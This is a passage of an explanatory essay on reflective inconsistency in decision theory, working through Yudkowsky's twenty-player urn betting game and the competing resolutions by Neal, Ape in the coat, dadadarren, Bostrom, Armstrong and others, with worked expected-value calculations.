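# Reflective inconsistency in decision theory and the perspective-based explanation of it

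## What is the puzzle?

Reflective inconsistency occurs when an agent makes conflicting judgements about the same choice at different times. She first judges one policy best, where a policy is a rule that settles in advance what to do after each possible observation. She then makes an observation she knew she might make, and judges it best to do something else, although her basic goals haven't changed. Economists usually call this dynamic inconsistency or time inconsistency. It is a puzzle for decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose under uncertainty, because the agent seems to reason correctly both times. The standard example is a betting game with two urns and twenty players, which grew out of a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posed in 2009.

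The statistician Radford Neal states the game clearly in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (2023). One urn holds 18 green balls and 2 red ones, and the other holds 2 green and 18 red. A fair coin decides which urn is used, and nobody sees how it lands. Each of twenty people draws a ball at random from that urn, keeps it and hides it from the others. Only those with green balls then vote yes or no on a bet, without knowing how the others vote. If they all vote yes, the group wins $1 for each green ball and loses $3 for each red ball, and all twenty people share the net gain or loss equally. A single no cancels the bet. The players may talk freely before the draw but not after it.

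Suppose they use the talk to settle on a policy for everyone. If we leave aside rules under which a player answers at random, there are only two: say yes on green, or say no on green. With the mostly green urn, yes brings the group 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = +$12. With the mostly red urn it brings 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52. The two urns are equally likely, so the policy of saying yes has an expected value of

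½ × 12 + ½ × (−52) = −20 dollars,

or a dollar lost per head. Saying no yields zero. Ex ante, then, which means as judged before anyone has made an observation, no is the better policy, and twenty sensible people will agree on it.

Now one of them looks at her ball and finds that it is green. She updates, that is, she revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule in the light of what she has seen. With the mostly green urn her chance of drawing green was 18 in 20, and with the mostly red urn it was 2 in 20. Green is therefore nine times as likely under the first as under the second, and since the urns started level, her probability for the mostly green urn rises from 0.5 to 0.9. She does the sum again:

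0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = +5.60 dollars.

The bet looks worth taking ex post, that is, as judged after the observation. The other green-ball holders are in the same position as her and can do the same calculation. If they all act on it, they take the bet they agreed to refuse, and the group loses an average of $20 per game.

Both sums are correct, but they average over different sets of games. In a thousand games in which everybody says yes on drawing green, a given player draws green in about 500. The urn is mostly green in 450 of those, so the group's total over the 500 is 450 × 12 − 50 × 52 = +$2,800, an average of +$5.60 a game. In the other 500 games she draws red. The urn is mostly red in 450 of those, and the total is 50 × 12 − 450 × 52 = −$22,800. Over all thousand games, the group's total is therefore −$20,000, an average of −$20 a game. The dispute is over which average should govern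 her answer.

Suppose the group gains *a* from the bet if the urn is mostly green and loses *b* if it is mostly red. Beforehand, the players refuse the bet whenever *b* is larger than *a*. A player who has seen green favours it whenever *b* is smaller than 9*a*. The reversal therefore occurs for any bet whose possible loss is more than one but less than nine times its possible gain. In the urn game, the ratio is 52 to 12, or a little over four.

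### Copies, paperclips and marbles

In Yudkowsky's version, an experimenter looks up the 256th binary digit of pi, which the subject has never worked out, while the subject sleeps. If the digit is 1, the experimenter makes twenty copies of the subject and puts 18 in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, 2 copies wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter then asks every copy in a green room whether to pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one, and does so only if they all say yes. The subject cares about all the copies equally. The expected values are the same as in the urn game, −$20 before going to sleep and +$5.60 on waking in a green room. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent who updates on this kind of evidence would want to change itself into one that does not.

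He had first suspected that the reversal came from counting something twice, once in the gains of the green-room copies, whose number varies, and again in the probability of being one of them. To rule this out, he replaced the money with paperclips. The agents in this variant want only for there to be as many paperclips as possible. If everyone in a green room says yes, the experimenter creates 1 paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys 3 if it is 0. If their answers conflict, the experimenter destroys 5. Beforehand, the bet is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1 paperclip. For an agent who has woken in a green room and updated, it is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6. The verdict still flips, even though nobody has a private interest and the size of the prize does not depend on how many people are in green rooms. The cause therefore cannot be selfishness or some peculiarity in how people care about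 copies of themselves.

The puzzle doesn't need the copies either. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter named Psy-Kosh asked what made the problem anthropic, meaning that it involves reasoning from the fact that one exists or from one's place among observers. Psy-Kosh proposed gathering twenty ordinary people, letting them confer, and having them draw marbles from one of two buckets. It is essential to the puzzle that all twenty draw without replacement and that everyone with a green marble has to answer. Yudkowsky then added a note to his post saying that Psy-Kosh had turned the problem into a non-anthropic one.

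The two versions have the same probabilities, payoffs and rule for combining answers. The pseudonymous writer Ape in the coat calls them fully isomorphic in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (2023), and points out that if the reversal was a good reason to stop updating on waking in a green room, it is an equally good reason to stop updating on the colour of a marble. Updating on the marble is much harder to give up, because inferring an urn's contents from a marble drawn at random is one of the most elementary uses of probability. An argument that forbids it has probably gone wrong somewhere, or has at least conflated two distinct things.

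### What sort of change of mind this is

People often revise their plans, mostly with good reason. *Reflective Inconsistency*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where Yudkowsky posted his problem, uses an example to show which revisions are inconsistent. On Tuesday, someone pays $5 for a chance to win $6 if a fair coin lands heads. If on Wednesday she thinks she would have been better off without the bet because the coin was going to land tails, that is hindsight, not inconsistency. If she thinks the bet was not worth the risk and she should have known better, she is reflectively inconsistent, because she disagrees with her earlier self about what to do given only what her earlier self knew.

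Drawing a green ball does not clearly excuse the holder's change of mind, because she has learned only that the condition in her own plan has come true. The plan was "if I draw green, I say no", and when she agreed to it she could already work out that green would raise her probability to 0.9. Neal writes in the discussion under his post that the problem is whether people who had good reason to agree on an action if they drew green will change their minds when they do draw it, even though they had fully anticipated that possibility.

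Reflective inconsistency does not arise with ordinary learning. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), a paper on how statisticians should choose rules for acting on data, gives a version of the short proof. Suppose an agent picks the rule with the highest expected payoff by her present probabilities. That expected payoff is a weighted average over the observations she might make. Each observation contributes the expected payoff of the act the rule prescribes for it, calculated with her updated probabilities and weighted by her present probability of making the observation. Now suppose that, after some observation with a positive probability, the rule prescribes an act that is not the best by her updated probabilities. Replacing that act with a better one, while leaving the rest of the rule alone, would raise the average, so the original rule could not have had the highest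 expected payoff.

A one-player game illustrates the proof. The player draws a ball, and if it is green she can accept or refuse a bet that pays $12 if the urn is mostly green and costs $52 if it is mostly red. After drawing green, she values the bet at $5.60. She draws green half the time, so the policy of accepting on green is worth $2.80 beforehand, against zero for refusing. She therefore plans to accept on green, and does so when she draws it. With twenty players the proof fails because it assumes that what the rule prescribes for green affects her payoff only when she sees green. In the urn game a player who draws red has no say, but her payoff still depends on what the common rule prescribes for green, because two or eighteen other people are following it. Changing the rule from refusing to accepting raises her expected payoff in the games where she draws green, but lowers it by more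 in the games where she draws red.

Economists have closely tied dynamic consistency to Bayesian updating. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), an agent has one ex ante preference among bets and a separate ex post preference for each signal she might receive. The paper includes a theorem that these preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if she updates by Bayes' rule under some way of perceiving the signals. So if such an agent reverses her plans, she cannot be a Bayesian, even one with mistaken ideas about where the signals come from. The players in the urn game update by Bayes' rule and correctly understand how the balls reach them, yet they still seem to reverse their plans. This does not refute the theorem, which concerns a single agent's bets, but it explains why the game looks paradoxical to anyone who knows the usual result.

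Most of the literature on choices that go wrong over time deals with a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for her retirement but, each time the moment comes, prefers one more small indulgence. She gives more weight to rewards that are close at hand, so as the small early reward approaches, she comes to prefer it to the large late one. Her evaluation of the outcomes changes even if she learns nothing new about the world. Odysseus, who had a related difficulty, expected the Sirens' song to lure him into danger and had his crew tie him to the mast. A green-ball holder, by contrast, still wants the same money for the same twenty people, all of it arrives together at the end, and she is not yielding to a temptation she disapproves of. When she is inclined to say yes, it is because she thinks yes is better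 for everyone, including those with whom she agreed to say no.

According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the inconsistency caused by impatience disappears if a person discounts exponentially, so that each further week of delay shrinks the value of a reward by the same proportion. This remedy does not help the green-ball holder, because she does not discount at all.

Preferences that don't change can also lead to trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with 1,001 settings and gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by a step too small to feel. At each setting he prefers taking the next step to stopping, but he also prefers the bottom setting to the excruciating top one, so his preferences are circular. The players in the urn game prefer more money for the group to less, which is not a circular preference.

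### The assumptions behind the reversal

The reasoning that leads a green-ball holder to say yes is short enough to set out in full.

1. A player who draws green should raise her probability for the mostly green urn from 0.5 to 0.9.
2. She should value the bet by what the whole group stands to win or lose, since all twenty share the result.
3. The bet goes ahead if, and only if, every green-ball holder says yes.
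4. Every other green-ball holder is in exactly her position and will answer as she does.
5. Therefore, if she says yes, the bet goes ahead and is worth +5.60; if she says no, there is no bet and the result is zero.
6. Therefore she should say yes.

Without the first premise, the value of the bet stays at −$20 and nobody changes her mind. The second premise matters too. Suppose each green-ball holder were betting for herself alone, to win $1 if the urn is mostly green and lose $3 if it is mostly red. She would turn this bet down before the draw, when it is worth −$1, and take it after seeing green, when it is worth +60 cents. But a plan to take it only on green would already be worth 30 cents before the draw, so she would be doing what she had planned. Pooling the money makes her answer on green matter to the people who draw red, and to herself in the games where she draws red. The philosopher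 Nick Bostrom suggested handling the shared result differently, with each person counting only her own part of the responsibility for it.

The third premise is a rule of the game that turns the players' answers into one outcome. The rule is needed because either two or eighteen people answer, but there is only one bet. In the version with copies, Yudkowsky added a $50 fine for everyone if the answers conflict, which gives the copies a strong motive to answer alike.

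*The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer dadadarren, notes that the fourth premise, unlike the others, is not part of the set-up and enters only when someone analyses the game. The premise is easy to grant for exact copies in identical rooms, but for twenty people with marbles it is an assumption about how alike they think. The two versions have equivalent probabilities and payoffs, but this does not guarantee that the assumption holds.

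Even if the fourth premise is true, whether the fifth follows depends on how an agent should weigh her options, and the two main theories of rational choice disagree about that. Causal decision theory (CDT) says that one should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. A player who follows CDT assumes that her answer cannot change the others' answers. If they are all going to say no, her yes would achieve nothing, however much she resembles them. Evidential decision theory (EDT) says that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. A player who follows EDT treats her own yes as a sign that people in her position say yes. If the players are similar enough, her yes is also a sign that the bet will go ahead, and the step to +5.60 is justified.

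The leading explanations disagree about these premises. Ape in the coat accepts 0.9 as the player's own probability but denies that it is the one to use for the group's bet. Neal uses 0.9 throughout and disputes the fifth step, because one player can stop the bet but cannot make it happen alone. Dadadarren accepts both probabilities and holds that the agreement before the draw and the choice after it are different decisions.

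## Should a green-ball holder use 0.9 or 0.5?

Ape in the coat and Neal both think the twenty players should refuse the bet, but they disagree about whether a player who has drawn green should use her 0.9 to value it. The proof that plans normally survive new information fails at one step in the urn game. Writing the proof in symbols helps show what could be wrong with using 0.9.

Suppose one person acts once, after making an observation. Let P(*o*) be her present probability of observing *o*, and let π(*o*) be the act that her policy π prescribes after *o*. Let E[U(π(*o*)) | *o*] be the expected utility of that act by the probabilities she will hold once she has seen *o*. The value of the policy, summed over all the observations she might make, is

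V(π) = Σ P(*o*) × E[U(π(*o*)) | *o*].

Each act appears in only one term of the sum, so she can maximise each term separately. Therefore, for every observation that has some chance of occurring, the policy that is best beforehand prescribes an act that will still be best afterwards.

In the urn game, let *g* be the answer that the common rule prescribes on green. Then

V(*g*) = P(green) × E[U(*g*) | green] + P(red) × E[U(*g*) | red],

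and *g* now appears in both terms. If *g* is yes, the value is ½ × 5.60 + ½ × (−45.60) = −20 dollars. A player who looks at her green ball and arrives at +5.60 has maximised one term and ignored the other, which she could safely do only if *g* did not occur in it.

The group has a bet to decide in every game, since even the mostly red urn holds two green balls and somebody always draws them. Any one member sees green in only half of those games, and most of that half use the mostly green urn. The group acts whenever someone sees green, which is certain with either urn and so is no evidence about which one it is.

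Ape in the coat asks why, if 0.9 is right, the players shouldn't agree from the start to take the bet, since they can foresee that everyone who votes will have updated to 0.9. Counting the green-ball holders over a thousand games answers this. About 500 games use the mostly green urn and have 18 green-ball holders each, and about 500 use the mostly red urn and have 2 each. A green ball therefore indicates the right urn for about 9,000 people and the wrong one for about 1,000, so 0.9 is accurate for each green-ball holder. But those 1,000 people are the only voters in half of the games.

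A single green ball can still be good evidence for the group. Suppose the players agree beforehand to bet if Alice, one of the twenty, draws green, and not otherwise. The group then gains an average of $5.60 each time it bets. Everyone who hears that Alice drew green should use 0.9 and welcome the bet. This reasoning fails in the original game because nobody fixes in advance whose ball will count.

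### The player and the Decider

In a solution from December 2023, Ape in the coat builds this difference into the meaning of "I". A player is someone who may see green or red, while a "Decider" always sees green by the rules of the bet. Because their possible observations differ, the two have different probabilities after seeing green, even when they are the same person.

The argument rests on a theorem that Ape in the coat calls the law of conservation of expected evidence. Under this law, a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible observation, weighted by how likely that observation is. For the player, that average is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. A Decider is certain to see green, so seeing it must leave her probability at 0.5 rather than raise it to 0.9. The group's bet depends on what Deciders do, so Ape in the coat uses 0.5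 to evaluate it, gets an expected payoff of −$20 and refuses.

To make the double standard look less odd, Ape in the coat compares two people who meet in the same room of a building. One visited a room at random, and the other went to a room fixed in advance. Both see the same colour, but it may be evidence only for the random visitor.

Ape in the coat also adds a second bet to the game. Each of the twenty players privately guesses which urn it is, winning $10 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. A player who has drawn green should guess the mostly green urn, and one who has drawn red should guess the mostly red urn. Either way, her expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8. They should all refuse the group's bet, which costs an average of $1 per player if they take it. If they all use 0.9 for both bets, they take the group's bet and average $7 each. If they all use 0.5 for both,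 they refuse the group's bet but have no reason to guess one urn rather than the other, so their guesses gain nothing on average. They average the full $8 only if they use 0.9 for the private guess and 0.5 for the group's bet.

The example shows that the best play is to make a personal bet at 0.9 and refuse the group's bet, but it doesn't show that a player needs two probabilities to do this. She could hold 0.9 throughout and refuse the group's bet because she is choosing her answer by what the common rule earns over all games, including those in which she draws red, and she would collect the same $8. So the two accounts disagree about how to describe her reasoning, and the winnings can't settle that disagreement.

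### Is it still one person with one probability?

In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, Neal objects that Ape in the coat abandons standard probability theory for a scheme in which a person has two probabilities for the same event. Neal thinks 0.9 is correct, and in the discussion under his post he compares denying it to telling civil engineers that they calculate the stresses in bridges wrongly.

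Ape in the coat correctly replies that "this person sees green" and "any person sees green" are different events, and that probability theory gives them different probabilities. The probability of the mostly green urn is 0.9 given that a particular player drew green, and 0.5 given only that at least one player did. Neal has no reason to reject either statement.

But a player who has drawn green knows both that she drew green and that someone did, and the first fact implies the second. Bayesian reasoning, as usually understood, requires people to condition on everything they know, so she discards evidence if she conditions only on the weaker fact. Ape in the coat's reply therefore explains where the 0.5 comes from, but not yet why a player who knows more than "someone drew green" should use it.

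Neal asked whether "I" now refers to a different person for each decision. Ape in the coat answered that who "I" refers to depends on the set of possible outcomes in the mathematical model, not on the decision, and that probability theory has no place for personal identity beyond that. If two people watch the same coin, the model treats them as one. Neal objected that "I" is unambiguous, because anyone can replace it with a description, such as a name, eye colour and date of birth, that is detailed enough to fit nobody else. Such a description supports 0.9 because it turns "I drew green" into a statement about a player whom one could have picked out before the draw, like Alice.

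The two also disagree about what needs explaining. Ape in the coat thinks the paradox is an inconsistency in beliefs and that Neal deals only with an inconsistency in actions. Neal sees no inconsistency in the beliefs, because a player should change her probability when she gets new evidence. He even accepts that she should now think it would be good, in expectation, if everyone with a green ball took the bet. If she could cheat and force them all to take it, and had no moral qualms, he thinks she would be right to do so. In the actual game she can't, and his solution depends on what she should expect the others to answer.

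The remark about cheating fits the case of Alice, though it may sound like a concession to the paradox. If only one player can force the bet and she plans to do so when she draws green, the plan has an expected value of +$2.80 before the draw, so she does not reverse her earlier preference by carrying it out. The bet goes ahead in every game, at an average loss of $20, only if all twenty players have that power and the same plan. A green ball gives the same evidence in both cases, but the cases differ in how many other players would force the bet on drawing green.

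Like Ape in the coat, Dadadarren thinks that both 0.5 and 0.9 have a place in the game, but he objects to how Ape in the coat chooses between them. Dadadarren argues that people should work out the correct probability and use it to decide which bets to accept. In Dadadarren's reading, Ape in the coat instead looks at the bets on offer and works back to whichever probability gives a sensible answer. Ape in the coat replied that both models exist before anyone mentions a bet, and that the terms of the bet only determine which model is relevant. On this view, insisting on one probability for all purposes would be like insisting that the sky is always blue or always black, when one can go outside and check whether it is day.

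Dadadarren then asked which probability Ape in the coat would use after drawing green and hearing that everybody else with a green ball had already said yes. Ape in the coat said 0.9, because the player would now be the only decider, and would therefore take the bet. This is the profitable choice, since taking the bet is worth +$5.60 and refusing is worth nothing. But dadadarren asked in what sense she is the only decider, given that the others' votes count exactly as much as hers. If the reason is that the outcome now depends on her answer, the same was true in the original game, assuming all green-ball holders answer alike, yet Ape in the coat used 0.5 there.

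The objection is a good one, and the contrast between "I may see either" and "always sees green" is not sharp enough to answer it, because in both cases the player may have seen red and someone was bound to hold a green ball. A sharper test would be to ask in which games her choice makes a difference. If she is choosing a rule for everyone, it makes a difference in every game, and half of all games have the mostly green urn. If the others' yes is already settled, it makes a difference only in the games where she holds green, and nine in ten of those have the mostly green urn. This test gives both of Ape in the coat's answers without looking ahead to see which of them pays. However, it tests only what she is choosing, not who "I" is or what she believes about the urn. Someone who adopts it can say that her probability for the mostly green urn was 0.9 all along.

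### Why not simply keep 0.5?

A probability of 0.5 gives the right answer to the group's bet but the wrong one when each green-ball holder bets separately. The players therefore can't use it for every bet, although the group's bet alone might suggest that they should never have updated on their balls. Yudkowsky drew a conclusion of this kind about waking in a green room.

Take again the separate bets that win each green-ball holder $1 if the urn is mostly green and lose her $3 if it is mostly red. Using 0.9, she values hers at +60 cents and accepts. The players would have approved of this beforehand, because with the mostly green urn 18 of them win a dollar each, and with the mostly red urn only 2 of them lose three dollars:

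½ × 18 × 1 − ½ × 2 × 3 = +6 dollars

for the group. A green-ball holder who insists on 0.5 values her bet at ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −$1 and refuses it. If they all do this, they give up an average of $6 per game and depart from the plan that they would have made before the draw. Refusing to update has created a reflective inconsistency where there wasn't one.

The players used a probability of 0.5 for each urn when they judged the plan, so the number is not wrong in itself. But they also multiplied the winnings by 18 and the losses by 2, because that is how many people would be betting. A green-ball holder who values her single bet at 0.5 leaves these numbers out. Updating on her ball accounts for them, since it gives her odds of 9 to 1, which is the same as 18 to 2. For the same reason, this example is no objection to updateless decision theory (UDT), which has an agent choose and follow the policy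 that is best by the probabilities held before any observation. UDT would value the policy of accepting at +$6 and accept. UDT is easy to confuse with simply using 0.5, because the two agree about the group's bet.

In the urn game proper, there is one bet with either urn, however many people vote on it. The green-ball holder's 0.9 still reflects the 18 and the 2, but the number of bets no longer does. If every green-ball holder credits herself with the whole result, the mismatch becomes large. There are 10 of them on average, each expecting +$5.60, which makes +$56 per game, while the group actually loses $20. The $12 gain enters this total 18 times and the $52 loss only twice:

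½ × 18 × 12 − ½ × 2 × 52 = +56.

### Sharing out the result

Bostrom's suggestion, which Yudkowsky reports from a conversation, corrects the total directly. A green-ball holder keeps her 0.9 but counts only her share of the responsibility for the outcome. She is one of 18 people responsible for it if the urn is mostly green, and one of 2 if it is mostly red. By this reckoning a yes is worth

0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = 0.60 − 2.60 = −2 dollars,

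and she refuses. On average there are 10 green-ball holders, and 10 × (−2) is exactly the −$20 that the players calculated before the draw.

Her updated probability for an urn is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the number of people who draw green from it. Dividing the payoff by that number cancels it, which leaves the original probabilities multiplied by the original payoffs, divided by the average number of green-ball holders. If the group stands to gain *a* with the mostly green urn and to lose *b* with the mostly red one, her expected share is 0.05 × (*a* − *b*). This is positive exactly when *a* is larger than *b*, which was also the condition for accepting beforehand, so no choice of stakes can produce a reversal.

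Bostrom made the suggestion about the version with paperclips, where nobody has any money to share. An agent in a green room would take credit for 1/18 of the paperclip created and blame for half of the three destroyed, so saying yes would be worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclip. This is a tenth of the bet's value in advance, which is −1 paperclip. Yudkowsky wrote that his initial reaction was "Ewwww", although he wasn't comfortable with the alternatives either.

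His distaste is understandable. An agent who wants more paperclips seems to have no reason to care how much of the credit is hers. Decision theory is about achieving good outcomes, and a gain for the group is no smaller because eighteen people helped produce it. If the fractions are more than a device for getting the right answer, someone has to explain what they measure.

Suppose the organiser picks one green-ball holder at random after the draw, and her answer alone decides the bet. If all green-ball holders would give the same answer, this game has the same results as the original. A player who has drawn green gives the mostly green urn a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The organiser then tells her she was picked. The chance of this was 1/18 if the urn is mostly green, since there are 18 green-ball holders, and 1/2 if it is mostly red, since there are 2. The news is therefore nine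 times as likely if the urn is mostly red, so her odds fall to 1 to 1 and her probability returns to 0.5. She values the bet at −$20 and refuses it.

She can also work out her answer before the organiser picks anyone. Her answer will matter only if the organiser picks her, so she multiplies each payoff by the chance of that:

0.9 × 1/18 × 12 − 0.1 × 1/2 × 52 = −2 dollars.

This calculation uses the same numbers as Bostrom's, but 1/18 and 1/2 are now the probabilities of an event, so she needs no theory of responsibility to justify including them. She gets the same result whether she multiplies by them as shares or learns that the organiser picked her and updates. Either way, she accounts for each green-ball holder having a smaller part in the decision when there are more of them.

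The random pick also shows that Ape in the coat's term "Decider" is ambiguous. A player who knows that she is *a* decider knows only that she drew green, so her probability should be 0.9. If she also knows that she is *the* decider, selected from the green-ball holders, it should be 0.5. The original game doesn't select a single Decider, so no player learns anything that would lower her probability from 0.9.

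The same goes for two people who meet in a green room. Suppose one chose a room at random from the twenty, and the organiser led the other to a green room picked at random from those available. Before the random visitor learns about her companion, her probability should be 0.9. Once she learns how the other person got there, the meeting becomes evidence. She had a 1 in 20 chance of choosing her companion's room under either distribution of colours, so she too should move to 0.5. The comparison supports two probabilities for people who know different things, which nobody disputes, but not for someone who knows everything that both of them know.

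### Whether the shares are more than bookkeeping

When the bet requires a yes from everyone with a green ball, the organiser no longer picks anyone, so 1/18 and 1/2 are no longer the probabilities of being picked. There is still an argument for keeping these fractions. Suppose each yes carries out its own fraction of the bet, so that every yes brings the group 12/18 of a dollar, or about 67 cents, with the mostly green urn and costs it $26 with the mostly red urn. As long as all green-ball holders answer alike, the group wins and loses exactly what it did before. But each player's yes now has its own effect, worth −$2 in expectation whatever the others do. People who are sure to answer alike get the same results under both rules, so it would be strange if they had to reason in opposite ways under them.

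The argument depends on the players answering alike. Under the fractional rule, a player who finds out that the others have said yes should still refuse, because her own yes would add only its own expected loss of $2. Under the unanimity rule, she should join them, because her answer now decides whether the bet is made. If she still divided responsibility among the players, she would refuse and give up a bet worth an expected $5.60 to the group by her own updated probabilities. Dividing responsibility therefore gives the right answer when the players choose together, but can give the wrong one when the others' votes are already settled.

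A player also can't work out from her evidence alone what number to divide by. Suppose the balls are also numbered from 1 to 20 at random, so that no two players see the same thing. For a player who draws green ball number 7, the probability is still 0.9, but she is now the only person with her exact evidence. If she divided by the number of people who have observed what she has, she would divide by one, get +$5.60 and say yes. She has to divide by the number of people whose votes the common rule covers, which is still 18 or 2. She must therefore already think of her answer as part of a joint choice before she can calculate her share of it. The method correctly calculates each player's share of a joint choice, but it doesn't explain why she should regard the choice as joint.

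The green-ball holder could not have worked out what to do from probability alone. Armstrong (2011) makes this point about a related puzzle, the Sleeping Beauty problem, in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the earlier waking. If she accepts the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were drawn at random from the actual observers in a chosen group, and on waking she gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), she favours a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in her situation it implies, and gives heads a probability of 1/3. Armstrong argues that neither probability settles what she should do, because that also depends on whether she may count the decision made at the other waking along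 with her own, and on how much responsibility she bears for a decision made jointly across both.

A bet shows how these interact. Each time Beauty wakes, she can accept a gamble that wins $2 on tails and loses *L* dollars on heads, and she cares about her total winnings. Before the experiment, she would want to accept if *L* is below 4, since tails would pay her twice. If she uses SIA with CDT, which counts only the effect of her present choice, she accepts on waking under the same condition, because 2/3 × 2 is more than 1/3 × *L* whenever *L* is below 4. She gets the same limit if she uses SSA with EDT, which treats her choice as a sign of what she does on both wakings. Armstrong notes that these two combinations generally lead to the same decisions, so her bets don't reveal which probability she holds.

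But if she combines SIA with EDT, she will accept any *L* below $8, which goes against her own plan when *L* is between $4 and $8. She counts the second waking twice, once in her probability for tails and again in the winnings she credits to her choice. She makes the green-ball holder's error in a simpler case, and halving her responsibility on tails would bring the limit back down to $4.

In the urn game, a green-ball holder cannot avoid the problem by switching between SSA and SIA. Twenty players exist whichever urn the coin selects, so if she regards herself as a random one of the twenty, both assumptions give 0.9 once she sees green. SSA gives 0.5 only if she regards herself as drawn from the green-ball holders alone, because then she was certain to see green. Ape in the coat's Decider reasons this way, and dadadarren criticises the Decider for this resemblance to SSA. A given player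 draws one ball per game, so there is no doubt about how to count her successes. Over many games, nine in ten of her green balls come from the mostly green urn, which supports 0.9 whatever one thinks of Beauty's probability for heads.

If she keeps the 0.9, she can avoid the reversal without dividing anything by counting only what her own answer causes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from a general result of this kind for exact copies, due to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. It applies to agents who follow CDT and assign probabilities to possible worlds in proportion to how many copies each would contain in their situation. In Yudkowsky's version of the game, with 18 copies in green rooms or 2, that rule gives 0.9. If all the copies are following the policy that was best beforehand, none of them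 will see anything to gain by doing otherwise.

Compatibility does not guarantee the best policy, because a worse one can pass the same test. If all the copies in green rooms are going to say yes, each of them, using 0.9, will be content to say yes too. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to many cases in which the other agents merely resemble the chooser, but they also describe cases in which a tiny change in her policy abruptly changes the others' behaviour. In those cases, no reasonable way of assigning such beliefs will always work. A green-ball holder may therefore keep both 0.9 and the agreement, provided she expects the others to keep the agreement.

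## Does one person's answer decide for everyone?

A player who draws green can stop the bet by saying no, but her yes has no effect unless every other green-ball holder also says yes. In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, Neal argues that +$5.60 is therefore the wrong figure for her decision. It is the value of the bet if all the green-ball holders take it, and she controls only one of their answers. She needs to know the value of her own yes, which depends on what she expects the others to do.

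Let *p* be the probability that each other green-ball holder says yes, and suppose, as Neal does, that they answer independently of one another. If the urn is mostly green, 17 other people hold green balls, and the chance that they all say yes is *p*¹⁷. If it is mostly red, only one other person does, and the chance is simply *p*. With her updated probability of 0.9, her yes is worth

F(*p*) = 0.9 × 12 × *p*¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52 × *p* = 10.8*p*¹⁷ − 5.2*p* dollars.

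Her no is worth zero whatever *p* is. Her answer is pivotal, meaning it changes the outcome given the others' answers, only when all the others say yes. For several values of *p*, the table gives the probability she should assign to the mostly green urn, supposing she is pivotal, and the value of her yes.

| Chance that each other holder says yes | Probability of the mostly green urn if she is pivotal | Value of her yes |
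|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | −$2.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | −$3.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | −$2.88 |
| 0.955 | 0.81 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 | +$3.96 |
| 1 | 0.90 | +$5.60 |

The losses arise because one other person is far more likely to say yes than seventeen people are to all say yes. If each says yes nine times in ten, the one other holder agrees 90% of the time when the urn is mostly red, but all seventeen others agree only 17% of the time when it is mostly green. Her yes is therefore more likely to take effect if the urn is mostly red. The bet breaks even when the probability that the urn is mostly green is 52/64, or about 0.81. Her own ball raises the probability above that, but supposing that her answer matters lowers it below 0.81 again unless *p*, the chance that each holder says yes, is more than about 0.955.

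Political scientists have studied this kind of reasoning in juries. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) describes work by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer on juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can change the result only if everyone else is voting to convict. If the others are relying on information she lacks, their agreement is a reason to doubt her own impression, and she may vote to convict despite it. Like the juror, a green-ball holder should ask what would have to be true for her vote to count. But she already knows what the others with green balls have seen, so being pivotal is evidence only about how many of them there are.

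### What she expects of the others

The players agreed to refuse. If a green-ball holder is certain that the others will keep to this, *p* is zero and saying yes is worth exactly as much as saying no. She has no incentive to break the agreement, so Neal finds no reflective inconsistency. If each of the others instead has a 5% chance of saying yes, her saying yes loses the group 26 cents on average, which gives her a positive reason to refuse. She has such a reason for every *p* above zero up to about 0.955, and the average loss is largest near 0.8.

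Above 0.955 the advice changes. If she has good evidence that the others are determined to take the bet, Neal thinks she should take it too, because her answer then really does decide whether it happens. A commenter objected that she should refuse even then, and suggested imagining that the players are playing for a charity, which sees only money coming in and going out. Neal replied by counting the charity's money. Suppose the other nineteen always say yes on green and she always says no. The bet still goes ahead whenever she draws red. She draws red from the mostly green urn in 1 game in 20 and from the mostly red urn in 9 games in 20, so the charity gets

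1/20 × 12 − 9/20 × 52 = −22.80 dollars

per game. If she says yes like everyone else, it gets −$20. Her principled refusal costs it another $2.80, because she can exercise her veto only when she holds a green ball, and nine times in ten that is when the bet would have paid. The commenter accepted this.

Neal's player draws green in half of all games, so the $2.80 is half of $5.60, and she could have worked it out before the draw. If the others' answers are held fixed, her own answer on green affects the result only when she draws green, so the proof that the best plan remains best after new information applies to her again. She may be disappointed in her colleagues, but she doesn't reverse her judgement of her own answer.

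### Two stable outcomes

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has written on decision theory, reached an analysis similar to Neal's in the discussion under Ape in the coat's post, though Neal published his before reading hers. She asks which policies a player would be content to follow if everyone else followed them. Always saying no passes this test, because one yes among refusals changes nothing. Always saying yes also passes, even though it costs the group $20 a game, because each green-ball holder is then certain to be pivotal. Taylor derives the first result from a general theorem that any policy that is best for the group passes such a test.

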